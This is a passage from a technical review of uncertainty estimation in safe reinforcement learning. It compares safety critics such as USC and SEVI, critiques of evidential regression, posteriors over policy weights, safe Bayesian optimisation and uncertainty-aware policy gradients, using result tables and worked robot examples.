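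A refinement step then gives each of the most uncertain samples an artificial cost. This is the average cost of its nearest confidently predicted neighbours, with closer neighbours counting more. If one neighbour has a cost of 0 at distance 1 and another a cost of 6 at distance 2, the artificial cost is 2. A penalty keeps the critic's predictions close to its previous ones during this step. Bethell and colleagues say the step reduces epistemic uncertainty, but it adds no observations. If all the stairwell's neighbours are ordinary floor, its artificial cost is zero, and the critic then predicts with less uncertainty that it is harmless.

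They compared USC with several other methods on six simulated tasks, with five runs each. The baselines included DDPG, a standard off-policy algorithm that ignores costs and on which USC builds. The table gives the average reward and cost per episode during training:

| Task (cost limit) | DDPG: reward / cost | Ordinary safety critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1) | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
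| CarGoal2 (5) | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 (5) | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.02 |
| CarButton2 (5) | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach (5) | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The paper's headline figure of about 40% fewer safety violations compares USC with DDPG on CarButton1. On the same task, USC's cost was 8% higher than the conservative critic's. USC's cost exceeded the limit in four of the six tasks, though only barely in CarGoal2.

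The other headline figure, an 83% lower gradient error, comes from CarGoal2, where USC's error was 0.10 and the ordinary critic's was 0.58. The cost map improved much more than safety did, since the average cost in that task fell by only 11%.

USC's clearest advantage was in completing tasks. In ten test runs after training, it succeeded every time in both button tasks, while the conservative critic succeeded in 70% and 80% of runs and the ordinary critic in 50% and 0%. But USC's average costs in those tests were 15.9 and 13.6, about three times the limit. Leaving out the refinement step raised the training cost in all six tasks, so the artificial costs helped on average despite the danger at places like the stairwell. Although USC uses a single network, it took up to twice as long to train as the other methods.

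USC measures uncertainty about the critic's parameters. Its matrix resembles the policy's Fisher matrix, which actor-side methods can use in a similar way, but it describes how much a cost prediction might change rather than how much the robot's behaviour might.

### SEVI and evidential outputs

An evidential network predicts a distribution over the possible answers and how much evidence supports it. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) introduced a version for numerical predictions, which was meant to learn both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty without sampling or training on unfamiliar examples. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) used this method for a safety critic that monitors a robot arm while the arm learns.

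The critic's target is the discounted probability of a future violation, the same quantity as in Recovery RL. SEVI converts it to log-odds, so that 50% becomes 0 and 12% becomes about −2, and treats the result as a draw from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. For each state and action the network outputs four numbers:

- m is the best guess for the mean.
- ν is the strength of the evidence for that guess, expressed as a number of imaginary observations.
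- α and β describe what the network has learned about the variance.

The expected variance of the target is β/(α − 1), which represents aleatoric uncertainty. Dividing it by ν gives the epistemic variance:

β / ( ν(α − 1) )

This is the rule that the variance of an average equals the variance of one observation divided by the number of observations. With α = 3 and β = 2, the aleatoric variance is 1, so two imaginary observations give an epistemic variance of 0.5, and 100 give 0.01.

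The loss falls as the network gives the observed target a higher probability. It also includes a penalty proportional to |error| × (2ν + α), so the same error raises the loss more when the network assigns stronger evidence to its prediction.

SEVI uses these outputs to decide when a separate recovery policy should take over. It switches when either the predicted risk or the epistemic variance reaches its threshold. For inserting a USB connector, the thresholds were 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for variance. An action with a predicted risk of 0.12 and an epistemic variance of 0.5 therefore triggers a recovery, although the risk threshold alone would allow it. In practice, SEVI trains two critics and uses the higher of their risk predictions and the higher of their variances, but it does not calculate uncertainty from their disagreement.

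Shithil and Liu trained the recovery policy beforehand on 200 demonstrations for the USB task, in which a person steered the arm away from near-failures. They then let a real arm practise in three separate three-hour sessions per method. The table shows the average number of unsafe events during a training run, for this task and two simulated ones, and the final success rate on the real task:

| Method | Block removal | Nut transport | USB insertion | USB success |
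|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 270 | 450 | 56 | 71% |
| Recovery, ordinary risk critic | 220 | 358 | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI, risk threshold only | 234 | 360 | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI, both thresholds | 154 | 310 | 15 | 83% |

The last two rows use the same type of critic and the same recovery policy. Adding the uncertainty threshold cut unsafe events by 53% on the real arm, and by 34% and 14% in the simulations. The real-arm result counts accidents during learning on a physical robot, which few of the studies of critic uncertainty have done. But a second threshold can also make the gate intervene more often, and that alone might reduce unsafe events. Kahn and colleagues had checked for such an effect by replacing their uncertainty estimate with a constant. The SEVI comparison did not include the corresponding check, a gate with only a risk threshold, set low enough to intervene equally often.

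When Shithil and Liu added distracting objects and rearranged the cables, SEVI predicted failures with 74% balanced accuracy, compared with 64% for an ensemble and 58% for both dropout and an ordinary critic. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on safe attempts with the accuracy on unsafe ones, so guessing would score 50%. SEVI still missed 43% of the unsafe attempts.

The single-network critic took 2.6 milliseconds per decision, and the ensemble took 8.2. Either would have been fast enough, because the arm acted only ten times a second.

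### Whether the outputs measure a lack of data

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, showed that the data do not determine the epistemic term in this loss. The predicted distribution of the target depends on ν and β only through the combination

β(1 + ν) / (να)

When α = 3, the pairs ν = 1, β = 2 and ν = 100, β = 3.96 give the same value, so they fit any set of observations equally well. Yet the epistemic variance is 1 for the first pair and 0.02 for the second. With SEVI's threshold of 0.45, the robot would switch to recovery only for the first pair.

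The penalty on evidence does not solve this problem, because it favours the smallest possible ν whatever the data are. Training ends before ν reaches zero, and Meinert and colleagues found that how far it falls depends mostly on the errors in the first rounds of training. Where the network fits the data slowly, ν ends up low. They conclude that the epistemic output reflects the speed of learning, and that only relative differences in it are meaningful. They also found that noise in the data affects the epistemic output. The evidence for the wet floor, where slips stay unpredictable, may therefore remain weak even after 10,000 crossings.

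*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) compared the uncertainty from evidential networks with a direct reference, the spread of predictions from an ordinary network trained 100 times on fresh samples of artificial data. The evidential networks' uncertainty differed substantially from this reference at every sample size, particularly where there were no data. Jürgens and colleagues explain that the penalty's strength sets the total uncertainty allotted to the training examples, and that the designer chooses this strength without knowing the right total. They prove only that some penalty strengths give a wrong answer. The simulation is stronger evidence, because none of the six strengths they tried came close to the reference.

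Shen, Ryu and colleagues (*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, 2024) proved that common evidential losses for classifiers train the network towards a distribution that does not depend on the sample size, so the network's uncertainty remains even with unlimited data. Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (*Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, 2023) found that a related classifier mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. SEVI uses a different loss, so these results apply to it only by analogy.

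Researchers who criticize evidential methods agree that they often work. Meinert and colleagues call the approach a useful heuristic because its uncertainty estimates tend to be high where training data are missing. Jürgens and colleagues point out that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only that inputs be ranked correctly by uncertainty. Shen and colleagues suggest training the single network to imitate a set of networks fitted to resampled data. This would restore the missing uncertainty about the model but also bring back much of the training computation that evidential methods avoid.

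Shithil and Liu trained the critic on 20, 100 and 200 attempts from one region where the USB task often fails, and its epistemic variance on new attempts fell with each increase in data. With a fixed dropout rate, the variance does not reliably fall in this way. The result is some evidence that the output measures epistemic uncertainty, but more data also let a network fit a region faster and more accurately, so the variance would also fall if the output measured speed of learning.

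The critic's targets are another difficulty, because SEVI computes them from the best guess m for the next state and leaves out the evidence behind it. The evidence for the corridor can therefore again look strong when it rests on only three passes at the stairwell.

SEVI's gate can tolerate an output on the wrong scale, because Shithil and Liu set its thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed attempts. A pessimistic estimate of the form mean + k standard deviations lacks this protection. But the output must still rank situations in the right order. If noise keeps the evidence at the wet floor weak while the stairwell resembles ordinary floor, the robot will call for help at the wet floor instead of the stairwell.

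## Why a posterior over policy weights is hard to define and to keep

Ensembles, distributional critics and evidential outputs all leave the actor with a single setting of its weights. Mani and colleagues attribute the lack of methods for representing uncertainty in the actor to the difficulty of maintaining an explicit posterior over policy parameters, which they call "generally infeasible" in deep on-policy learning. Part of that difficulty is the amount of computation required, but it is also unclear what such a posterior would describe. The training program sets the actor's weights θ and can read their exact values, so there is literally no uncertainty about them.

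### What "uncertainty about θ" can mean

Suppose the robot's policy has only one parameter θ, the distance in metres that it keeps from the edge of the stairwell. After the latest update θ is 0.5. Three things remain unknown:

- **The best setting.** If the floor has good grip, the best distance may be 0.3. If the floor is slippery, it may be 0.8.
- **The performance of the current setting.** At 0.5 metres, the robot may fall on 1% of its passes or on 10%.
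- **The noise in the last update.** Twenty episodes moved θ from 0.6 to 0.5. Another 20 episodes from the same policy might have moved it to 0.45 or 0.65.

One of these uncertainties can shrink while the others stay large. If the robot kept a distance of exactly 0.5 metres for a million more passes, its performance at that distance would be almost certain, but the best distance would still be uncertain because the robot would never have tried 0.3 metres. Conversely, if an unknown share of the falls comes from a faulty wheel that fails equally often at every distance, the best distance may be clear while the rate of falls there is still uncertain. An update with a tiny learning rate has almost no noise, even if the agent has learned little.

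The critic already estimates the current policy's performance, and its error bars describe the uncertainty in that estimate. A distribution over the policy weights θ would add information only if it described uncertainty about the best value of θ or noise in the updates to θ.

### The missing likelihood

For the best setting, the natural tool is Bayes' rule:

p(θ | data) = p(data | θ) · p(θ) / p(data)

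The prior p(θ) describes how plausible each setting of the weights is before any data is seen. The likelihood p(data | θ) is the probability of the data if θ is correct, and p(data) makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1. Choosing a prior is awkward because a single weight has no intuitive interpretation (Chang, 2021, *Bayesian Neural Networks*). The standard choice is a normal distribution centred on zero, but Chang warns that sensible-looking priors can have unintended effects on the posterior.

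The likelihood is a bigger problem. In supervised learning it comes from labels: a setting of the weights gains credit for each correct answer to which it gave a high probability. Reinforcement learning supplies states, actions and rewards, but no correct actions. The probability of a recorded episode is

p(s₀) · Π π(aₜ|sₜ; θ) · p(rₜ, sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

where Π multiplies over all steps. Only the factor π depends on θ. The others describe the environment and cancel out when one compares two settings of the weights.

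Suppose a bold policy drives past the stairwell with probability 0.9 and a careful one with probability 0.1, and both are equally plausible beforehand. If the robot drives past and falls, Bayes' rule gives the bold policy a probability of 90%, and the fall plays no part in the calculation. The 90% is the correct probability that the bold policy was driving, given only that the robot drove past, but the agent already knew which policy was driving.

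One popular response is to build a likelihood from the reward. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews this approach, which adds an imaginary observation that the agent's action was optimal. The probability of this observation is proportional to the exponential of the reward, so conditioning on it makes high-reward behaviour more probable.

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, object that the result generally has no close relation to the agent's real uncertainty. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability. All the other actions give slightly less than 1, so the uncertain action has a 50% chance of being the best. The exponential formula uses only that action's average reward,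 which is zero. With unscaled rewards, it gives the action a probability of about 4% when there are ten actions and 0.4% when there are 100. Most of the remaining probability goes to actions that cannot be the best. An action known to give zero reward would get the same probability as the uncertain one.

The width of such a posterior also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by 100 leaves the best policy unchanged, but near a peak it makes the distribution over θ ten times narrower. The designer can undo this with a scale factor, but the choice of that factor then sets the amount of uncertainty.

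### A posterior that starts from the environment

An agent can have a genuine posterior over the best policy if it has beliefs about its environment, in the form of a probability distribution over possible environments. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) starts from such a distribution. Each environment has its own optimal policy, so the distribution over environments implies one over optimal policies. Thompson sampling, an old exploration method, samples from this posterior indirectly. Before each episode, the agent samples an environment from its beliefs, computes the best policy for it and follows that policy until the episode ends.

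The agent must keep to one policy for the whole episode. Tarbouriech and colleagues describe a chain of states with a reward of either +1 or −1 at the far end and a tiny penalty for each step. The optimal plan is either to leave at once or to go all the way. If the two rewards are equally likely, going on has a 50% probability of being the best action in each state. An agent that tosses a new coin in each state gets through ten states about once in 1,000 episodes, while Thompson sampling needs two episodes on average. A useful posterior must therefore represent how decisions depend on each other as well as how uncertain each one is.

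Computing this posterior exactly is intractable except in the simplest problems, and sampling from it requires a model of the environment that the agent can solve. Acting on it is also risky, because it weights each policy by its probability of being the best and ignores the harm the policy could do if it is not. If the passage by the stairwell is equally likely to be a useful shortcut or a trap, a robot using Thompson sampling has a 50% chance of going through it in the first episode. If it stays out, it samples again before the next episode.

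### Demonstrations as labels

In imitation learning, the actor copies an expert, whose actions serve as correct labels. If the expert turns away from the stairwell, the factor π(a|s; θ) measures how well the policy agrees with that label, and the same calculation as before now gives the careful policy a probability of 90%.

Thakur, van Hoof and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Aware Learning from Demonstrations in Multiple Contexts using Bayesian Neural Networks*, fitted such a posterior with a method called Bayes by Backprop. It gives every weight a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation, and adjusts both to minimise

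−E[log p(demonstrations | θ)] + KL( q(θ) ‖ p(θ) )

where q is the fitted distribution and E averages over weights drawn from it. The expectation favours settings that reproduce the expert's actions, and the KL divergence holds q close to the prior. The program then runs the network with several settings drawn from q, and uses the average output as the action and the standard deviation as the uncertainty.

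Thakur and colleagues tested this on a real pendulum that a motor had to swing up and balance. The learner trained with one weight attached to the pole and was then tested with others. It earned less reward where its uncertainty was higher, so the uncertainty could serve as a warning of failure. In simulation, the learner stopped and requested demonstrations when its uncertainty was well above its average on earlier tasks. With two requests, it earned more over a series of tasks than a learner that requested help on every new task. The first two tasks had deliberately been made similar, which favoured the selective learner. With the tasks in random order, it earned nearly as much as the learner that always asked, with fewer requests.

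Two related methods use the uncertainty to decide who controls the robot. Both build on DAgger, in which an expert labels the states that the learner visits. *DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017) sampled the learner's action many times with dropout. In the main experiment, the learner acted only if at least 60% of the samples were close to the expert's action, and otherwise the expert acted. On a simulated running robot, the learner and expert together earned as much reward as the expert alone, while other versions of DAgger lost reward during training.

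A year later, the same group replaced dropout with an ensemble in *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018). They let the learner act only if its average action was close to the expert's and the networks agreed with each other. When they tested each condition separately, agreement among the networks gave a better combination of learning and control than closeness to the expert. The reason was clear on a simulated pendulum, where the learner's action matched the expert's by chance in some unfamiliar states, many of them dangerous. The closeness test let the learner act in those states, while the agreement test mostly kept it near states the expert had labelled.

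In the running experiments, "safety" meant the joint reward of learner and expert, so the results show that the learner did little damage to performance, but accidents were not counted. The posterior also describes what the expert would do rather than what is dangerous. Menda and colleagues assume that experts keep away from danger, so unfamiliar states are riskier, and they concede that this fails where an expert must often pass close to a hazard. If a person steers the robot past the stairwell every day, the networks will agree there, even if the gap is very narrow. Both methods also relied on an expert who was always available to take over, which a reinforcement learning agent cannot count on.

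### Data that depend on the policy

The usual rule that a posterior's standard deviation shrinks as 1/√n assumes n independent observations of a fixed quantity. Even with a usable likelihood, the data would violate this assumption.

Consecutive steps of an episode are not independent, which Mani and colleagues say makes the effective sample size hard to estimate. If 20 episodes contain 20,000 steps but only as much information as 20 independent observations, using n = 20,000 makes the standard deviation about 32 times too small. The effective sample size may also differ from place to place. Fifty camera frames from one pass at the stairwell amount to little more than one observation of the danger.

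The policy also determines which data the agent collects. After each update, an on-policy algorithm must either rebuild the posterior from one small batch or carry over evidence collected under earlier policies. Suppose the robot learns to stay away from the stairwell. New batches then contain no evidence about the stairwell, so a posterior built only from them returns to the prior there. Keeping the old evidence avoids this, but that evidence includes advantages for an earlier policy rather than the current one.

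A sampled policy also needs testing. Five critics can evaluate a proposed action without the robot taking it, but five actors can only propose actions. The spread of those proposals is measured in units of behaviour, such as degrees of steering. A spread of ten degrees is harmless in an open hall but not beside the stairwell, so the agent needs a critic or a trial to find out which proposals are dangerous. If 5% of the policies in a posterior are unsafe, a designer who tries out 50 of them has a 92% chance of running at least one unsafe policy.

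Reweighting old data can replace some trials, but only for policies similar to the one that collected the data. If a new policy is 5% more likely than the old one to take each recorded action, a 100-step episode gets a weight of 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130, and a few such episodes would dominate the estimate.

### Many settings for one policy

Different weights can produce the same behaviour. If two units in a hidden layer swap all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network's output does not change. A layer of 64 units has 64! possible orders, about 10⁸⁹, so a network with two such layers has about 10¹⁷⁸ equivalent weight settings for every policy.

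Reordering the hidden units within a layer of a policy network changes its weight vector but not its behaviour. If the prior treats all units alike, the exact posterior has the same peak at each reordered version, so its spread greatly exaggerates the uncertainty about behaviour. Its mean is also useless, because averaging two versions that differ by one swap makes the two swapped units identical, which usually yields a different policy. Approximations avoid this by describing the neighbourhood of a single peak. This loses nothing when the other peaks are copies, but it also leaves out peaks that represent different policies, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.

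### What a posterior would cost

Take an actor with 60 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and two outputs. Counting a bias for each unit, it has

60·64 + 64 + 64·64 + 64 + 64·2 + 2 = 8,194

weights. A normal distribution over them needs a covariance matrix, which records how errors in each pair of weights go together. Since the matrix is symmetric, it has 8,194 · 8,195 / 2, or about 33.6 million, distinct entries. At four bytes each they take up 134 megabytes. Inverting the matrix takes roughly half a trillion multiplications, about a second's work for a modern graphics processor. For a small robot's actor, then, even the full matrix fits on an ordinary computer. With a million weights, the matrix has about 5 × 10¹¹ distinct entries, which fill two terabytes, and inverting it takes nearly two million times as much work.

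Estimating the matrix is harder than storing it. If an update uses 20 episodes and each contributes one gradient, the data provide information about at most 20 of the 8,194 directions in which the weights can change, and the prior determines the posterior in the rest.

Exact sampling does not help. Chang describes Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws a long series of samples from the posterior, as too slow for deep networks, because each step needs all the data and the number of steps explodes with the number of weights. Cheaper approximations store only part of the covariance:

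| Form of posterior | Numbers stored, 8,194 weights | Numbers stored, 1 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Full covariance | 33.6 million | 500 billion |
| Variances only (diagonal) | 8,194 | 1 million |
| Variances plus 20 directions (low-rank) | 172,074 | 21 million |
| Full covariance of the last layer only | 8,515 | 8,515 |

The last row assumes that the larger network also ends with 64 units feeding two outputs.

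A diagonal posterior, like the one Thakur and colleagues used, only doubles the number of parameters. But it treats the errors in different weights as independent, so it cannot represent cases where the data determine a combination of weights but not each weight separately. Suppose two weights have a correlation of −0.99 because their sum is well known but their difference is not. The best diagonal fit by the KL criterion then gives each weight only 14% of its true standard deviation. Chang notes that diagonal posteriors can be badly overconfident between separate regions of data. For a robot with plenty of data from two corridors, the posterior could be overconfident in an unexplored passage between them.

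A low-rank posterior adds a few directions in which many weights vary together. It can keep some decisions consistent with each other, as the chain example requires, but someone has to choose the directions. If they come from the variation in recent gradients, the directions may not reflect a hazard that is absent from recent data.

Last-layer methods put a distribution only on the final layer and leave the others fixed. Chang recommends a few probabilistic layers at the end of the network as a practical compromise, because uncertainty in many successive layers is redundant and adds computation. But if the earlier layers map the stairwell and the ordinary floor to the same 64 numbers, each policy sampled from the posterior behaves the same way in both places.

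After ordinary training, the Laplace approximation centres a normal distribution on the trained weights and makes it narrow in directions where the log posterior curves down steeply. The distribution can take any of the forms in the table. The approximation assumes that training has reached a peak. An actor in the middle of training has not reached one, and its objective may curve upwards in some directions, where the formula gives a negative variance. Replacing the curvature with the Fisher matrix prevents negative variances, and Mani and colleagues assume a normal distribution of this form.

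Storage and computing time do not make a posterior over policy weights infeasible. Thakur and colleagues kept an approximate one and used it to control a real machine. The approximations make the distribution easy to store, but none of them provides the missing likelihood or the effective sample size, so in reinforcement learning the designer still has to choose what the distribution means and how wide it is.

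### Performance as a function of a few parameters

If a policy has only a few parameters, an agent can keep a posterior over the policy's performance instead of its weights. The agent runs the policy with parameters θ, measures its performance, and treats the measurement as the true performance plus noise. This gives an ordinary regression problem with a proper likelihood.

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced an algorithm of this kind, SafeOpt. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which nearby settings have correlated values. SafeOpt uses one to predict the results of untried settings, and tries only those whose pessimistic prediction is safe.

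Suppose the safety margin of every setting has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before any trials, and negative margins are unsafe. The robot measures a margin of 1 at its starting setting, with negligible noise. At a setting whose margin has a correlation of 0.9 with the first, the predicted margin is 0.9 with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44. Two standard deviations below the mean is 0.03, so the robot is allowed to try this setting. At a setting with a correlation of 0.8, the lower bound is 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.4, so the robot is not allowed to try that setting yet. A good result at the nearer setting can raise the bound at the farther one, which lets the set of permitted settings grow outwards.

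*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended SafeOpt to safety limits that are separate from performance. From the permitted settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, the algorithm tries the most uncertain one. It needs at least one safe setting to start from. On a real four-rotor drone, it tuned two parameters of a controller in 30 five-second flights without trying any setting below the safety threshold, although the search range included values that would certainly have crashed the drone. The threshold only ruled out flying clearly worse than the initial controller. In another experiment, with a different controller, a search without the safety constraint eventually tried an unsafe setting.

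If its assumptions hold, SafeOpt guarantees with high probability that every trial is safe, but those assumptions are hard to check. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) points out that implementations usually set the margin to two standard deviations instead of the value the theory prescribes, so the guarantee no longer holds. Berkenkamp and colleagues did this on the drone. The correct value depends on a bound on how irregular the true performance function can be, which engineers currently cannot derive from what they know about a machine. In simulations, both the two-standard-deviation margin and a wrong bound led to safety violations. Fiedler and colleagues propose using a limit on how fast performance can change with the parameters instead, which engineers can sometimes get from physics or a good simulator. *Safe Bayesian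 optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) addresses another common assumption, that the noise is equally large at every setting and rarely extreme.

Safe Bayesian optimisation is limited mainly by the number of parameters it can tune. Wendl and colleagues describe it as restricted to a few, and note that it typically ignores the step-by-step structure of a task. In the drone experiment, for example, the algorithm reduced the 350 measurements from each flight to one performance figure. SafeOpt also searches a grid, so with ten values per parameter it has 100 settings to search for two parameters and ten billion for ten.

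*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024) reports that safe optimization methods may struggle to enlarge the safe set when there are more than about ten parameters. On an artificial problem with 1,000 parameters, SafeOpt could not expand beyond its starting points. The paper's method compressed the 1,000 parameters to 50, searched near the best safe setting so far and outperformed the alternatives on both reward and safety, partly because only 40 dimensions affected the result. The method also relaxes the safety guarantee by requiring each trial to be safe only with a chosen probability. If that probability is below 50%, the algorithm can accept settings based on an optimistic prediction instead of a pessimistic one.

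This approach is poorly suited to the small actor's 8,194 weights. Gaussian processes commonly measure similarity by the distance between parameters, so two settings that differ only in the order of their hidden units can be far apart by this measure even though they produce the same policy. An actor with random initial weights also has no safe setting to start from.

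## Substitutes for a posterior over policy weights

Safe Bayesian optimisation works for about ten parameters, while even a small actor has 8,194 weights. Methods for actors of that size replace the posterior over weights with a distribution over something easier to learn from data. Some estimate the error in the policy gradient, some learn a spread of policies from reward, and others keep a posterior over the environment's dynamics and compute one cautious policy from it.

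### Uncertainty about the gradient

An agent can't observe the best weights, but it can measure the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises the return. The usual estimate is the average over M episodes of

R(ξ) · u(ξ)

Here ξ is an episode, R(ξ) is its total reward, and u(ξ) is the gradient of log π(a|s; θ) summed over its steps. This average is correct in the long run but varies widely from batch to batch. In *Bayesian Policy Gradient and Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Ghavamzadeh, Engel and Valko (2016) instead compute a posterior over the gradient. Their work extends two conference papers from 2006 and 2007.

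One approach puts a Gaussian process on the unknown return of every possible episode and treats the return of each episode the agent has run as a noisy measurement. Because the policy gradient depends linearly on the returns, the posterior over returns gives a normal distribution over the gradient. Its mean is the direction to follow, and its covariance describes the likely error in that direction.

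The Gaussian process needs a measure of how similar two episodes are. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues use the Fisher kernel, u(ξ)ᵀF⁻¹u(ξ′), where F is the Fisher matrix for whole episodes. Two episodes count as similar if they would push the weights in similar directions. With this kernel, the posterior over the gradient has an exact formula. A second version of the method puts the Gaussian process on the product R(ξ) · u(ξ) and uses a related kernel.

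In the simplest test, an episode was a single action drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the reward equalled the action. The true gradient with respect to the mean action is 1. With 10 samples, the ordinary estimate had a standard deviation of 0.438 across runs, and the Bayesian estimate had one of 0.050. With 100 samples, the standard deviations were 0.140 and 0.000001. The test was unusually easy, because the reward had no noise and the kernel could represent it exactly.

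The covariance can also control the size of the update. In a control task with two policy parameters, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues multiplied each step by

1 − v/v₀

where v₀ is the variance of the gradient before any data and v is the variance afterwards. In their model v₀ is one more than the number of parameters, so here it is 3. If a batch reduces the variance to 0.6, the step has 80% of its full length. This version earned better returns than the ordinary gradient with 5, 10, 20 and 40 episodes per update. Without the multiplier, the Bayesian method did worse than the ordinary gradient when it had only five episodes, because its estimate still depended heavily on the prior.

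The same rule would be of little use for a deep actor. Each episode removes only about one unit of variance, however many weights the actor has. With 8,194 weights, 20 episodes lower v from 8,195 to about 8,175, so the rule cuts the step to 0.24% of its full length. A higher learning rate could compensate, but the multiplier would then be little more than a count of episodes.

A more serious problem for safety is that the covariance does not depend on the returns. It is computed only from the states and actions, through u(ξ), and an assumed noise level. If the robot drives past the stairwell in exactly the same way in two batches but falls at the last step in one of them, the error bars on the gradient are the same for both. Accidents also tend to end episodes early, and Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that the method performs worse when episodes differ in length.

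Their Bayesian actor-critic avoids the problem with episode length by learning from single steps. Each step is an observation of the form

r = Q(s, a) − γ Q(s′, a′) + noise

A Gaussian process infers all the values of Q together, so uncertainty about the values of later states affects uncertainty about earlier ones. The posterior over Q determines the posterior over the policy gradient, so in this method the uncertainty about the actor's update comes entirely from the critic's uncertainty. The gradient's covariance is a weighted sum of the critic's covariances, with weights that describe how strongly each action's value influences each policy parameter.

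On a task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the Bayesian actor-critic found a good policy with five episodes per update, while the ordinary gradient needed 40 to reach similar performance. But the policy had only 48 parameters, and the updates used only the posterior mean. The improvement therefore came from a more accurate gradient, and the experiment did not test whether the covariance is useful.

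### Uncertainty-Aware TRPO

Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Policy Optimization*, apply the same idea to deep actors by changing the trust region. Every sampled state and action gives one noisy estimate of the gradient. Let ĝ be the average of n such estimates and Σ the covariance of a single one. If the samples are independent and have no heavy tails, then with probability at least 1 − α the true gradient g lies in the ellipsoid

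(g − ĝ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (g − ĝ) ≤ σ² Rₙ²

Rₙ² = (1/n) · ( d + 2√(d · log(1/α)) + 2 log(1/α) )

where d is the number of weights and σ² is a bound on the spread of the standardised samples, equal to 1 if they are normal. This is the many-dimensional form of an ordinary confidence interval.

For a proposed change ε to the weights, the predicted gain is ĝᵀε. The smallest gain that any gradient in the ellipsoid allows is

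ĝᵀε − σRₙ √(εᵀΣε)

Like the pessimistic estimates of a critic, this is a mean minus a multiple of a standard deviation, but it applies to the gain from an update instead of the value of an action. It leads Queeney and colleagues to replace the Fisher matrix F in the trust region with

M = F + cRₙ²Σ

so that the update has to satisfy ½ εᵀMε ≤ δ. The designer chooses c, and c = 0 gives ordinary TRPO.

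Suppose two weights affect behaviour equally, so that F is the identity matrix, and both have an estimated gradient of 1. TRPO changes both by the same amount. Now suppose every sample gives the same gradient for the first weight, but the gradients for the second vary widely, so that cRₙ²Σ has 0 and 3 on its diagonal. Then M has 1 and 4 on its diagonal, and the update changes the first weight four times as much as the second.

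The radius Rₙ² is meant to account for the amount of data. For the small actor with 8,194 weights, 4,000 samples and 95% confidence, it is

(8,194 + 313 + 6) / 4,000 ≈ 2.13

The number of weights divided by the number of samples accounts for 2.05 of this. Raising the confidence to 99% only increases the total to 2.15. The radius is large because the ellipsoid has to cover errors in all 8,194 directions at once. Rₙ is 1.46, so for normal samples the bound subtracts 1.46 times the standard deviation of a single sample. The standard error of an average of 4,000 samples is 63 times smaller than that standard deviation, so the bound lies 92 standard errors below the predicted gain and, taken literally, would rule out almost every useful update.

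Queeney and colleagues therefore set c to 0.0006, so that the policy changes as much on average as in TRPO. With this value, the 95% can't be taken literally. Since the number of weights and the batch size stay fixed during training, Rₙ² is constant, and only Σ distinguishes a well-informed update from a poorly informed one. The formula also treats steps as independent samples. If the 4,000 steps held only as much information as 20 independent samples, Rₙ² would be 426.

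Estimating Σ from the batch is unreliable when accidents are rare. As a simplified case, suppose that driving closer to the stairwell gains 1 in most episodes but loses 100 in the 2% of episodes that end in a fall. On average it loses about 1. Two thirds of 20-episode batches contain no fall. In those batches every episode gains 1, so the estimated variance is zero and the method moves the robot towards the edge without reducing the step size. In a batch with one fall, the average is a loss of about 4 with a standard deviation of 22. The method then limits the step sharply, even though the step would move the robot away from the edge, because the trust region treats ε and −ε alike.

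A small batch leads to errors in M as well. With far fewer samples than weights, the estimated matrix contains no information about many directions, and an update can move a long way along them without appearing to change the policy. Queeney and colleagues confine the update to directions the batch does describe:

1. They multiply the estimated M by a small number of random vectors. The results all lie in directions about which the batch has information.
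2. They build a set of perpendicular axes from these results.
3. They solve for the update within this small space and convert it back into changes to the weights.

The stored products are compact enough to average over successive batches, so the estimate of M can include some older data.

They compared this algorithm, UA-TRPO, with TRPO on four simulated walking and swimming robots. The actors had between 4,800 and 5,800 weights and were updated every 1,000 steps, which could be as little as one episode. Almost 40% of the updates TRPO proposed changed the policy at least twice as much as intended, as measured by KL divergence, and almost 20% changed it at least three times as much. TRPO's final check shortens such updates. UA-TRPO's proposed updates were close to the intended size without that check.

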